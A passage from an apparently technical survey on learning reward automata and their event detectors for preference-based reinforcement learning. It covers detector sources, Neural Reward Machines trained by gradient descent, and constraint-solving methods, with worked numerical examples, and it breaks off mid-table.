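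In an office with two coffee machines, for example, the designer can give each machine its own identity and still write "any coffee machine" on an arrow. If the person later turns out to dislike the coffee from one machine, the labels already distinguish the two.

FORM still needs a labelling function, which now has to recognise objects and their properties. It also learns from traces that the environment marks as having reached the goal or not, rather than from comparisons. The timings measure computation, so they do not show how many answers a person would have to give.

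### Code, trained classifiers and vision-language models

In a simulator, the easiest detector to build is a few lines of code that read the positions of objects. Camacho and colleagues hard-coded their detectors in simulation, though they are sometimes cited for learned visual detectors. They suggest using hand-written rules over sensor readings on a real robot, or training convolutional networks to detect the relevant objects. In their hardest task, placing three coloured blocks in their bins, the agent with a reward machine learned a good policy in about 2,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for an agent with the same shaped rewards but no information about the current node. This is evidence that correct labels help, but not of how well a trained detector would do.

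One of their smaller experiments suggests why detectors may need their own supervision. The robot had to stack one red block on another, and the right action depended on whether it was already holding a block. The image showed this, because a held block was missing from the table, but a network trained on the shaped rewards often gave picking and placing nearly the same value. When the simulator changed the colour of the blocks whenever the gripper held one, the same kind of network learned the task about as well as the one with the reward machine. A visible event can be hard to learn from reward alone, which matters for methods that train the detectors only through the reward or preference loss.

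*SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements for supervised image models. The researchers collected 815 photographs of a university campus and marked where a robot could pull over in an emergency, where a taxi could drop someone off, and where a car could park. The score is the area where the predicted and marked regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. A fine-tuned segmentation network called SegFormer scored 68, 71 and 66 on new pictures from the area it was trained on, but only 56, 52 and 50 in a different area. A designer who trains a coffee-machine detector in one building should expect a similar drop in another.

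Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input, need the least preparation because the designer only has to describe the event. In the same study, GPT-4 with vision scored between 29 and 42 when used directly on these concepts. Grounded-SAM, a model that finds objects from their names, worked much better as one component of a larger program. However, such open-vocabulary models were poor at recognising types of terrain, so Modak and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate network for that. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the task was to mark places in still photographs, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would notice a spill in a video. The designer can check a candidate on hand-labelled clips, but needs a fair number of them, because a detector that finds all of 100 real spills could still be missing 3% of spills in general.

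### Events from demonstrations

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, start without a list of events. They assume that successful demonstrations pass through the important intermediate states more often than through others, and find these states in four steps:

1. A camera records the demonstrations, and a pre-trained image network turns each frame s into a vector φ(s).
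2. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of vectors. It does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. The frame closest to the centre of each group becomes its prototype, s\*.
4. Each prototype defines a proposition, which is true when the distance between φ(s) and φ(s\*) is below a threshold κ.

The order in which the demonstrations visit the prototypes then gives the arrows of the automaton.

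This method recovered the correct automaton in all five simulated block tasks, from one to six demonstrations each. A script controlled the demonstrating robot, and Baert and colleagues tuned κ and the clustering parameters separately for every task. They compared the recovered automaton with one whose detectors used the true block positions and allowed an error of 5 cm. Agents trained with the two automata learned at similar rates in most tasks, but in the three-block stacking task the true positions led to a higher reward. Occasionally a block was in the right place but the frame was too far from the prototype, so the recovered automaton stayed in the same state until the episode ended.

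Each prototype is a picture of the whole table, which limits how far the method scales. Placing three blocks in any order took six demonstrations, and showing every transition with four blocks would take at least twelve. The clusters also reflect what happens often in good trajectories, which is a more serious problem for learning preferences. An expert who never spills coffee provides no frames of a spill, so the event that failed the same-label test would still be missing.

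SYNAPSE (SYmbolic Neural-Aided Preference Synthesis Engine) can add such an event because the person explains their choice in words. In the driving tasks, a user steers the robot to a good spot and says why it is good, for example that the robot is on the sidewalk, blocks nobody and is far from any people or cars. A language model extracts the objects and relations from this explanation, and the vision models find the objects. If a relation such as "far" is new to the system, it asks the user to explain it, and the design also allows it to ask for demonstrations. The language model then writes a short program with the numbers left blank, and a solver fills them in so that the program agrees with as many of the demonstrations as possible.

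With 29 demonstrations for the emergency task, the program scored 76 in the familiar area and 74 in the new one. SegFormer had 224 labelled images for the same task. A program like this looks like a good way to obtain a proposition such as "at a good drop-off point", but it evaluates a single moment, so the automaton would still have to handle the order of events.

### Thresholds from comparisons and rewards

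If the raw data consist of meaningful numbers, such as positions or speeds, finding an event mostly means finding a threshold. Bewley and colleagues learn thresholds from comparisons. They first fit a score to each trajectory, then build a decision tree over the features of individual steps. They repeatedly add the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then prune the tree. Each leaf is a region of the feature space with its own reward.

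They tested this on simulated aircraft, with 1,000 comparisons generated from a known reward function. In one task the agent had to follow another aircraft without flying below an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and included a split at exactly that altitude. The true reward also had an ideal distance of 20 to the other aircraft, but the smallest distance at which the tree split was 43.3, possibly because too few of the comparisons depended on it. Some splits used features that the true reward doesn't use. Performance stayed reasonably good until about 20% of the answers were wrong, which is encouraging for use with people.

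The leaves could serve as propositions for an automaton. Exactly one leaf applies at each step, so 17 leaves would give 17 labels rather than 2¹⁷. However, the tree explains preferences by adding up rewards for single steps, so nothing in fitting it favors creating an event that matters only through its order. No split on position can explain why people prefer one of the two coffee trajectories that visit the same cells equally often. The tree would single out the coffee machine only if the data included comparisons with agents that never visit it.

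Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, do away with the labelling function and write conditions on the observations directly on the arrows. In a continuous office, the arrow for reaching the office might carry the guard 4 ≤ x < 5 and 4 ≤ y < 5. Guards that lead from one node to different nodes must never hold at the same time, and together the guards at each node must cover every possible observation, so the next node is always unambiguous. (The same name belongs to an earlier and different machine in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), whose conditions can refer to the entire trajectory so far.)

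Krug and Neider's learning algorithm, LSRM, begins with a machine that has a single node. It trains an agent until the reward from the environment differs from the machine's reward, stores that trajectory as a counterexample, and infers a new machine that fits all the counterexamples. The user supplies either the possible guards or only templates for them. If given templates, the algorithm also finds the constants. FORM cannot find constants, so, as Krug and Neider point out, someone has to specify in advance the interval that counts as an event. They report that their methods outperform standard reinforcement learning and match existing reward machine methods in both discrete and continuous environments.

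Without labels, the sufficiency condition applies to the observations instead. If no variable records how much coffee is in the cup, no guard can detect a spill. The variables must also mean something by themselves. Baert and colleagues use images of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, and a simple inequality over those 196,608 numbers is unlikely to pick out a coffee machine. Finally, LSRM observes a reward at every step, so it can locate where its machine went wrong, whereas a comparison of two whole trajectories shows only that something in one of them has the wrong value.

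| Source of the detector | What the designer supplies | Evidence | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator code | Rules and exact object positions | Simulated robot arm | Camacho and colleagues |
| Supervised image model | Hundreds of marked images | Campus photographs; 12 to 18 points worse in a new area | Modak and colleagues |
| Clusters in demonstrations | One to six demonstrations and tuned thresholds | Five simulated tasks with a scripted expert | Baert and colleagues |
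| Language and demonstrations | Explanations and about 29 demonstrations | Campus photographs; ratings from ten people on another task | Modak and colleagues |
| Reward tree | Numerical features and comparisons | 1,000 simulated comparisons per run | Bewley and colleagues |
| Guards on observations | Meaningful variables, with guards or templates | Simulated environments with observed rewards | Krug and Neider |

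No detector in these experiments came from people's comparisons of trajectories. The reward tree's method is closest to learning one that way, while SYNAPSE has the best evidence from real people.

### Whose boundary a proposition follows

Modak and colleagues distinguish factual concepts, such as a red door, from preferential ones, such as a good place to stop, on which people can reasonably disagree. Many events in a reward automaton look factual but have a preferential part. People agree on what an office is, but one person may consider the coffee delivered when the robot reaches the doorway and another only when the cup is on the desk.

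Suppose half of the judges are doorway judges and half are desk judges, and they compare a robot that stops in the doorway with one that goes to the desk. The doorway judges are indifferent and choose at random, and the desk judges always choose the desk, so together they choose the desk 75% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 fits this with a score difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which describes a population where everyone mildly prefers the desk, although none of these judges has that preference.

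Asking again can separate these two cases. If everyone really has a 75% chance of choosing the desk, two answers agree 62.5% of the time, whether they come from one person or from two. In the mixed group, two different people also agree 62.5% of the time. However, when the same person answers twice, a desk judge always agrees with the earlier answer and a doorway judge does so half the time, which makes 75% overall. People who agree with themselves more than with each other probably have different concepts or different values, and pooling their answers hides this. (The calculation assumes that they don't simply remember their first answer.)

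The simplest remedy is to keep both boundaries as separate propositions, "in the doorway or beyond" and "at the desk", and let each person's automaton use the one it needs. Adding a proposition usually doubles the alphabet, but here it adds only one label, because a robot at the desk is always past the doorway. With m nested boundaries, the alphabet has m + 1 possible labels.

The alternative is a separate detector for each person, and SYNAPSE provides some evidence on this from human participants. Ten participants each arranged objects on a dinner table in five tasks and explained their choices, and the system learned a program for each participant. It then used the programs to produce arrangements for the same five tasks and three new ones, and each participant rated the arrangements from their own program and the others'. Every participant gave the highest average rating to their own program.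 Table settings are a matter of taste, so people may differ more about them than about "coffee delivered", but the result is a reason not to assume that one person's detector will suit everybody.

A mismatch can also arise when the annotators who label images for the detector are not the judges who compare trajectories. The detector learns the annotators' definition of an event, which may differ from the one the judges use. If the annotators count the doorway as part of the office and the judges do not, the detector gives the same label to a robot in the doorway and a robot at the desk, even though the judges consistently prefer one to the other. More images from the same annotators would only make the detector better at reproducing the wrong boundary, so the judges should label at least the borderline cases themselves.

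## Learning detectors and automaton together by gradient descent

So far the detectors have come before the automaton. Both can also be parts of a single model trained by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. An ordinary automaton can't be trained this way because it is always in exactly one node, so a tiny change to a detector either has no effect or sends the automaton to a different node. Neural Reward Machines replace these jumps with probabilities. The published versions learn from rewards that the agent observes as it acts, so learning from comparisons requires a different loss.

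### An automaton made of probabilities

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) combines an event detector, called a symbol grounder, with an automaton in matrix form. The detector is a neural network g with parameters θ that takes the observation s⁽ᵗ⁾ at step t and outputs a probability for each symbol. Exactly one symbol applies at each step, so each symbol corresponds to a whole label, and "nothing here" is also a symbol.

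Each symbol j has a transition matrix Tⱼ, whose entry in row u and column u′ is the probability of moving from node u to node u′ when j occurs. A reward matrix R gives the probability of each possible reward at each node. The model then repeats three calculations at every step:

p⁽ᵗ⁾ = g(s⁽ᵗ⁾; θ)

q⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σⱼ pⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ · (q⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ Tⱼ)

r⁽ᵗ⁾ = q⁽ᵗ⁾ R

Here q⁽ᵗ⁾ is the belief over nodes, and q⁽⁰⁾ puts probability 1 on the initial node. The second line computes the belief that would follow each symbol and averages these beliefs, weighted by the symbols' probabilities. If the detector is always certain and every row of every matrix contains a single 1, the model is an ordinary reward automaton with outputs on its nodes.

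Suppose that, in the coffee task without decorations, the detector gives the frame at the coffee machine 0.8 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "nothing", and the frame at the office 0.9 for "office" and 0.1 for "nothing". With the correct transition matrices, the belief changes as follows.

| | *Start* | *Has coffee* | *Done* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the coffee-machine frame | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
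| After the office frame | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

If *done* always gives a reward of 1 and the other nodes give 0, the model predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.72. Umili and colleagues train with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the observed reward. If the agent received 1 at the office, the loss at that step is −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33. Since 0.72 is 0.8 times 0.9, gradient descent raises both probabilities, so the coffee detector learns from a reward that arrived later, in a different room.

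Any part of the model can start from prior knowledge and stay fixed. In their experiments, Umili and colleagues supplied the correct automaton and trained only the detector, using episodes the agent collected while learning to act.

They found that the detector learned very little from a reward given only on completion. In one of their tasks, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, which requires an automaton with eight nodes. A successful episode shows only that the last observation was one of the three items, not which one it was or where the other two were. They therefore used rewards that rise as the automaton gets closer to its final node, which gives the eight nodes four different reward values. With these rewards, agents did almost as well as agents with the true labels, and clearly better than agents with a recurrent network, a neural network that carries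 a memory from step to step but has no explicit nodes.

Accurate reward predictions can hide a poor detector for a long time. Umili, Argenziano and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy while the agent learned in *Visual Reward Machines*, an earlier version of the method from 2023. The model predicted the rewards of whole sequences fairly well from the beginning, but its detector reached its best accuracy only after about 800 of the 1,000 episodes. The model was especially slow to learn the symbol for the door, because only an episode that completes the task shows what the door does.

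### Training the matrices too

Gradient descent can also recover an automaton when the symbol sequences are given. Umili and Capobianco (2024) did this in *DeepDFA* and report that the method scaled better than combinatorial search and was less sensitive to noise.

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the detector and the automaton at the same time. Both begin with no knowledge of the task, and the designer chooses only how many symbols and nodes the model has. Raw parameters θ_T and θ_R take the place of the known matrices:

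T = softmax(θ_T / τ)  R = softmax(θ_R / τ)  p⁽ᵗ⁾ = softmax(g(s⁽ᵗ⁾; θ) / τ)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total. The model applies it to each row of the matrices separately. The temperature τ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the largest number. For the numbers 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 0.1 the first option gets more than 0.9999. As τ approaches 0, the model therefore approaches an ordinary automaton.

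Dewidar and Umili used a temperature of 0.5. A fixed temperature this low makes the model's choices sharper at the start of training, but it cannot guarantee discrete ones, because halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every raw number, and training can halve those numbers again. To force the model towards a true automaton, one has to lower the temperature during training or round the matrices at the end.

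The experiments used a grid with several items. In the map environment, the model received the agent's coordinates. In the image environment, it received a picture of the grid, 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each. There were eight tasks:

- Four tasks asked the agent to visit two items in any order, three items in any order, two items in sequence, or two items in sequence plus a third at any time.
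- The other four combined a visit to two items, in any order or in sequence, with one or two items that the agent had to avoid throughout.

The model had five symbols and either 5 or 30 nodes, so its transition matrices had 125 or 4,500 entries in total. Dewidar and Umili ran each method five times per task with different random seeds. The baseline was an agent with a two-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

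The fully learnable model generally earned more reward than the baseline, and its advantage was greatest in tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for touching a forbidden item, which pinpoints the step that went wrong. Results were similar for coordinates and images, and for 5 and 30 nodes.

This is good evidence that one can train the two parts together, but it has important limits. Five was the true number of symbols, which Dewidar and Umili acknowledge a designer will often not know. Training used an observed sequence of rewards, which people who compare videos do not provide. Dewidar and Umili report only the rewards earned during training, not whether each symbol matched a real event or whether the learned automaton was correct.

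The similar results for 5 and 30 nodes are a reason to take that last limit seriously. Visiting three items in any order takes eight nodes, and visiting two in sequence and a third at any time takes six, so no five-node automaton can represent either task exactly. The model could still perform well because the agent received the whole belief q⁽ᵗ⁾, a list of five continuous numbers, which can carry more information than the name of one node. The model might therefore work as a small recurrent network, in which case rounding it to an automaton would lose part of what it had learned.

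### One detector for many known tasks

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out that the original Neural Reward Machine experiments, whose set-up Dewidar and Umili reused, kept the items in a fixed layout, so an image detector could succeed by memorising one picture per item. Pannacci and colleagues instead place the items at random in every episode.

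They also return to known automata, but use many of them. Each task is a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, and avoid lava until then". They translate 10,000 training formulas into automata in advance. Each formula gets its own Neural Reward Machine with fixed matrices, and all the machines share one detector.

The agent receives 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. The earlier detector learned very little from such sparse rewards, but here the same items appear in different roles across the formulas, so the tasks together narrow down what each symbol can mean. Pannacci and colleagues keep the episodes that contain a nonzero reward and those in which the predicted symbols wrongly imply success or failure. The second group is useful because it gives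 the detector definite mistakes to learn from.

They tested the method in a 7 by 7 grid with five kinds of item and in FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured zones. The table gives the average return (maximum 1) for agents that learned the detector and agents that had the true labels.

| Environment and tasks | Learned detector | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences of items | 1.000 | 1.000 |
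| Grid, much longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Grid, sequences with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| FlatWorld, sequences of zones | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FlatWorld, two sequences instead of one | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, sequences with a zone to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 |

Pannacci and colleagues also measured the detector directly. In the grid it converged within a million frames, about 5% of a full training run, and in FlatWorld its accuracy exceeded 95%. Agents with perfect labels also failed in the last row, so the failure there came from the difficulty of learning how to act rather than from the detector. Returns alone would have given the wrong impression of the detector.

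All the symbols in these experiments depend on where the agent is, and no two apply at once. An event like a spill may be harder to handle, since it can happen anywhere and can coincide with arriving at the office. One could give every combination of events its own symbol, but the alphabet would be much larger.

### One number for a whole trajectory

An older line of work is closer to comparisons in one respect, because its supervision applies to whole trajectories. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, suppose that a person who watches a trajectory carries a hidden state h from step to step, which influences how they value what they see next:

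G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

A reward automaton has the same structure, with nodes in place of h. Early and colleagues instead train an LSTM to represent h as a pair of continuous numbers. They train it only on the total score of each trajectory, from which it must infer the individual rewards.

They generated the scores for five tasks from known reward functions. In the Key task, the agent earns a reward for being in a treasure zone only if it has first collected a key, and its observations don't show whether it has the key. The table gives the mean squared errors of four models on this task.

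| Model | Error in total score | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total directly | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts step rewards and adds them up | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current observation as an extra input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model predicts totals best but is almost as bad at step rewards as the model without memory. Building the sum into the model evidently helps it learn usable step rewards from judgements of whole trajectories. The loss for comparisons below also builds in the sum.

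Early and colleagues also swapped some of the scores between trajectories to simulate unreliable judges. On four of the tasks, the last model generally outperformed a memoryless model with perfect data until at least 30% of the scores were wrong. The exception was step rewards in a task where the treasure changes from harmful to valuable halfway through.

In the Key task, the hidden state separated trajectories by whether the agent had the key, but also by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected where it had started. Anyone inspecting such a model has to plot its hidden state to find out what it contains. Early and colleagues left tests with human judges and image observations to future work.

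### A loss for comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a test of a Neural Reward Machine trained on comparisons, so what follows is a derivation rather than a reported result. Two published methods are related. Alinejad and colleagues use a known automaton to generate comparisons instead of learning an automaton from comparisons. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes learning the weights of a temporal-logic formula from preferences, by gradient descent or random search.

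The first change is to replace R with a vector w that has one learned number per node. In the original model, the agent observes which reward values exist, and R only has to assign them to nodes, but comparisons don't reveal these values. With w, the expected reward at step t is q⁽ᵗ⁾ · w.

The second change is to add up these expected rewards and use the totals as scores in the Bradley-Terry model, which then gives the probability P that the person prefers A:

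G(A) = Σₜ q_A⁽ᵗ⁾ · w

loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The target y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. If they judged A and B equally good, one can set y to 0.5, a convention that *RENEW* (2026) describes for preference learning in general. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

If the person judges only by the final node, the score is q⁽ᵀ⁾ · w, where T is the last step. The summed version needs some care, because w pays on every step that the automaton spends in a node. An agent that waits in *has coffee* would collect that node's reward again and again. To pay only when the automaton moves, as in the coffee task, one can give each pair of nodes a reward ρ(u, u′) and use

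expected reward at step t = Σⱼ pⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ Σᵤ Σᵤ′ q⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾(u) · Tⱼ(u, u′) · ρ(u, u′)

with ρ(u, u) set to 0.

In each version, the gradient for any parameter θ of the detector or the automaton is

∂loss/∂θ = ((P − y) / β) · (∂G(A)/∂θ − ∂G(B)/∂θ)

The first factor is the error in the predicted preference, so surprising answers change the model most. The second is how much the parameter affects the difference between the two scores.

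### Two nodes and one comparison

The smallest useful example has single-step trajectories and two nodes, *not delivered* with value 0 and *delivered* with value w = 1. A "delivery" event moves the automaton from the first node to the second. The detector gives this event a probability of 0.9 in trajectory A and 0.3 in trajectory B, so the beliefs over nodes are (0.1, 0.9) for A and (0.7, 0.3) for B.

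The scores are 0.9 and 0.3, which differ by 0.6. With β = 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.646. If the person does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.646 ≈ 0.437 and the error P − y is −0.354.

This error reaches the detector through the scores. Suppose the detector computes each probability p from a raw output z by p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Then, as z changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for A and 0.21 for B. The table shows the derivatives and the result of one gradient step of size 1.

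| | Derivative of the loss | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of delivery in A | −0.032 (for z) | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Probability of delivery in B | 0.074 (for z) | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| Value w of *delivered* | −0.213 | 1.000 | 1.213 |

The predicted preference rises from 0.646 to 0.679. The detector has learned something about two unlabelled images, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Changing only w would have raised the prediction to 0.674, and changing only the detector, to 0.650.

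Training with this gradient also relies on the assumption that the event explains the preference. If the robot in B delivered the coffee but the person preferred A only for its smoother driving, the same step would still lower the probability of delivery in B, making the detector less accurate.

### Large rewards and uncertain detectors

Training can fit the preferences by raising the reward w instead of improving the detector. If people choose A 99 times out of 100, the model can match this by setting w to ln 99 / 0.6 ≈ 7.7, without changing its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The predicted preferences would be nearly perfect, but the detector would still assign a probability of 0.3 to a delivery in B.

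Penalising large values of w discourages this. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such a penalty because comparisons don't determine the reward of each step uniquely. It also penalises rewards that vary a lot over time, but this second penalty suits an automaton less well, since a reward for delivering coffee should be zero until the delivery and then jump.

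A better remedy, at least for final-node judgements, is to change where the model takes the average. The loss above averages the score first and then predicts the preference. However, the person saw what happened, so from their point of view each robot either delivered the coffee or didn't. One can instead predict the preference for each pair of final nodes and average those predictions:

P = Σᵤ Σᵥ q_A(u) · q_B(v) · 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_u − w_v) / β))

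If the detector's uncertainties about the two trajectories are independent, the four possible cases in the example are as follows.

| What happened | Probability | Preference for A if w = 1 | Preference for A if w is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A delivered | 0.63 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Both delivered | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither delivered | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only B delivered | 0.03 | 0.269 | 0 |
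| Average | | 0.639 | 0.80 |

For w = 1, the result is close to the earlier 0.646. For large rewards the two losses differ greatly, because with this loss no value of w can raise the prediction above 0.80. The prediction can match people who choose A 99 times out of 100 only if the detector becomes more certain. Summed rewards have no equally short formula, since the total depends on the whole sequence of nodes, but one could estimate the average by sampling sequences.

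### Getting the training to start

The detector and the automaton each learn only if the other already carries some information. If all the transition matrices are the same, it doesn't matter which symbol occurs, and the gradient for the detector is zero. If the detector gives the same probabilities for every image, two trajectories of equal length have the same score, and the gradient for the automaton is zero. If all the values in w are equal, neither learns from trajectories of equal length. Random starting values avoid gradients of exactly zero, but learning may be slow, and different starting values may lead to different solutions.

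Comparisons make this harder because they carry so little information. In one experiment with recorded data, *Visual Reward Machines* used 40 episodes of 30 steps, with an observed reward at each step, or 1,200 rewards in all. Pairing up the same episodes for comparison would give 20 answers, none of which would show when anything important happened. It therefore seems unwise to start with an untrained detector. A designer could begin with one of the supervised or pre-trained detectors from the previous section, keep some labelled images, and minimise

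total loss = comparison loss + λ · labelling loss

where λ sets how strongly the labels hold the detector in place. The comparisons can then adjust the boundary of "delivered" towards what the judges mean by it, without letting the detector drift to something unrelated. Even a detector that predicts every preference need not have learned the events that the designer had in mind.

The results of Pannacci and colleagues suggest that asking judges about several tasks could provide more information. Judges could watch the same videos and say which robot was better at delivering coffee, then which was better at delivering mail. Each task would have its own matrices and rewards, but all the tasks would share one detector. Pannacci and colleagues knew the automaton for every task, though, so it is unclear how much sharing a detector helps when the automata are also unknown.

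People can also give reasons for their preferences. The model in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* also learns to predict reason labels for the preferred trajectory. For an automaton, a reason such as "the other one spilled the coffee" would show that a spill occurred somewhere in the rejected video. If pₜ is the detector's probability of a spill at step t, and we treat the steps as independent, the probability of at least one spill is 1 − Πₜ(1 − pₜ), which gradient descent can raise. The reason identifies the event, which a comparison alone cannot do, but it still doesn't identify the frame.

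### Rounding the result

A trained model of this kind can also predict preferences that no automaton over its symbols could represent. Suppose the detector gives "office" a probability of 0.95 when the robot arrives with a full cup and 0.85 when half the coffee is missing. With a reward of 22 for a delivery and β = 1, the scores differ by 2.2, so the model correctly predicts that nine out of ten people prefer the full cup. The model has no symbol for a spill, so it encodes the missing coffee in the probability it gives "office".

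Rounding each observation to its most probable symbol makes the two trajectories a same-label pair, and the predicted preference falls to 0.5. A designer should therefore round both the symbols and the matrices before measuring how well the model predicts new comparisons, and run the test for missing events on the rounded labels. If accuracy drops sharply after rounding, the probabilities carried information that the automaton lacks. Lowering the temperature during training should reduce the drop, but if the missing event has no symbol of its own, the model will become unable to fit the preference.

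## Learning detectors and automaton together by constraint solving

A constraint solver avoids the need to round the probabilities that gradient descent produces. The designer describes the labels and the automaton with yes-or-no variables and writes down conditions on them, and the solver searches for values that meet every condition. The result is an ordinary automaton and a definite label for every state. However, the environment must have finitely many states, and every condition must be true, because a single false one can exclude the correct automaton.

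### Hidden triggers in observed rewards

An early version of this approach, *Detecting Hidden Triggers* by Gregory Hyde and Eugene Santos, learns from rewards the agent observes. It looks for reward conflicts, which are pairs of steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. For example, the move from (4,5) into the office at (4,4) earns 1 with coffee and 0 without.

Hyde and Santos use an integer program to assign a node to the beginning and end of every recorded step, without propositions or a labelling function. Every trajectory must start in the initial node. The same transition from the same node must always lead to the same next node, and if both nodes and the transition are the same, the reward must be the same. They first allow two nodes and add another whenever no assignment exists. Among the possible assignments, they choose the one with the fewest transitions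 that change the node. These transitions are the hidden triggers. In the coffee task, the trigger is stepping onto the coffee machine.

Agents using this method learned to perform optimally on four OfficeWorld tasks. Coffee delivery took about four conflicting trajectories and 0.1 seconds of solving, but patrolling A, B, C and D took 44 trajectories and 12,000 seconds. When the task was to deliver coffee and mail in either order, the agent sometimes settled on one order, and the learned automaton then had fewer nodes than the true one.

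Each trigger belongs to one transition, so a second coffee machine would need its own trigger, and the result would not show that both machines provide coffee.

### Histories that must end in different nodes

Shehab and colleagues do group states under shared labels, without observing any rewards. Their learner uses the behaviour of an expert agent that knows the task. The expert chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that favour better actions and depend only on its state and the automaton's current node. The learner receives the *history policy* π_h(a | s, τ), the probability that the expert takes action a in state s after passing through the sequence of states τ. It doesn't receive the labels or the nodes.

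In the coffee task, an expert at (4,6) without coffee will usually move left to the coffee machine, whereas an expert with coffee will usually move down towards the office. The position is the same, so the node must be different. In general, if

π_h(a | s, τ) ≠ π_h(a | s, τ′)

for some state s and action a, then τ and τ′ must end in different nodes.

To turn this into a problem for a solver, Shehab and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one label and define two sets of variables:

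- bⱼₚᵢ is 1 if label p moves the automaton from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise.
- Lₚₖ is 1 if state k has label p, and 0 otherwise.

For each label p, the variables bⱼₚᵢ form a matrix Bₚ. The effect of visiting state k is the matrix of whichever label k has, which one can write with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) as

M(k) = (B₁ ∧ L₁ₖ) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L₂ₖ) ∨ …

For a trajectory τ through the states k₁, …, k_t, multiplying these matrices gives the final node:

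v(τ) = M(k_t) · … · M(k₂) · M(k₁) · (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ

The vector on the right has its 1 at the initial node, and v(τ) has its 1 at the final node. If the expert acts differently after two histories τ and τ′, the problem includes the constraint v(τ) ≠ v(τ′).

The other constraints require each label to lead from each node to exactly one next node, and each state to have exactly one label. The first state always gets label 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in the labels' names. The designer can also require that a label that leads into a node keeps the automaton there when it repeats, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do for compressed traces. For a grid of 16 cells and an automaton with four nodes and four labels, the solver has 64 variables for the automaton and 64 for the labelling of states. Once it has found the automaton and the labelling, existing inverse reinforcement learning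 methods, which infer rewards from behaviour, can supply the reward for each arrow.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the predecessor of this method, used the same kind of constraint on pairs of label traces but needed the labels in advance. In one example, the agent patrols four rooms in order. With known labels and histories of up to six steps, the solver found six automata, all of them the true one with its nodes renamed. With unknown labels and histories of the same length, the later method found 1,152 solutions to a patrol task of the same form, only 36 of which were correct. The predecessor's published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the method to demonstrations and includes examples with a robotic arm and real data from mice.

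### How long the histories must be

Longer histories can reveal more differences in behaviour, but only up to a point. If S is the set of states and the automaton has at most u_max nodes, Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| · u_max²

are enough. An environment with 100 states and a limit of four nodes gives 1,600 steps.

The proof runs the true automaton and a candidate side by side. At each moment, the environment's state, the true automaton's node and the candidate's node form one of at most |S| · u_max · u_max combinations. A history longer than this must repeat a combination, and cutting out everything between the two occurrences does not change where either automaton ends. So if a long pair of histories shows that the candidate is wrong, cutting out these loops yields a short pair that also shows it.

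The experiments needed histories much shorter than the worst-case bound. For the patrol grid, the bound is 16 · 4² = 256 steps, but histories of nine steps gave only correct solutions. Because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, even nine steps produced about 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs that had to end in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues grouped these pairs by final state and gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 from each group.

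### Choosing which histories to extend

The active version starts with short histories and keeps a sample of the solutions that fit them. It then looks for pairs of slightly longer trajectories that some of these solutions assign to the same final node and others to different nodes, ideally with an even split. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories in an evenly split pair, the pair eliminates half of the sampled solutions. The method queries the 250 best pairs, adds the new constraints, solves again and lengthens the trajectories by one step.

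On the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues started from complete histories of six steps and compared the active method with an exhaustive search:

| | All histories | Selected histories |
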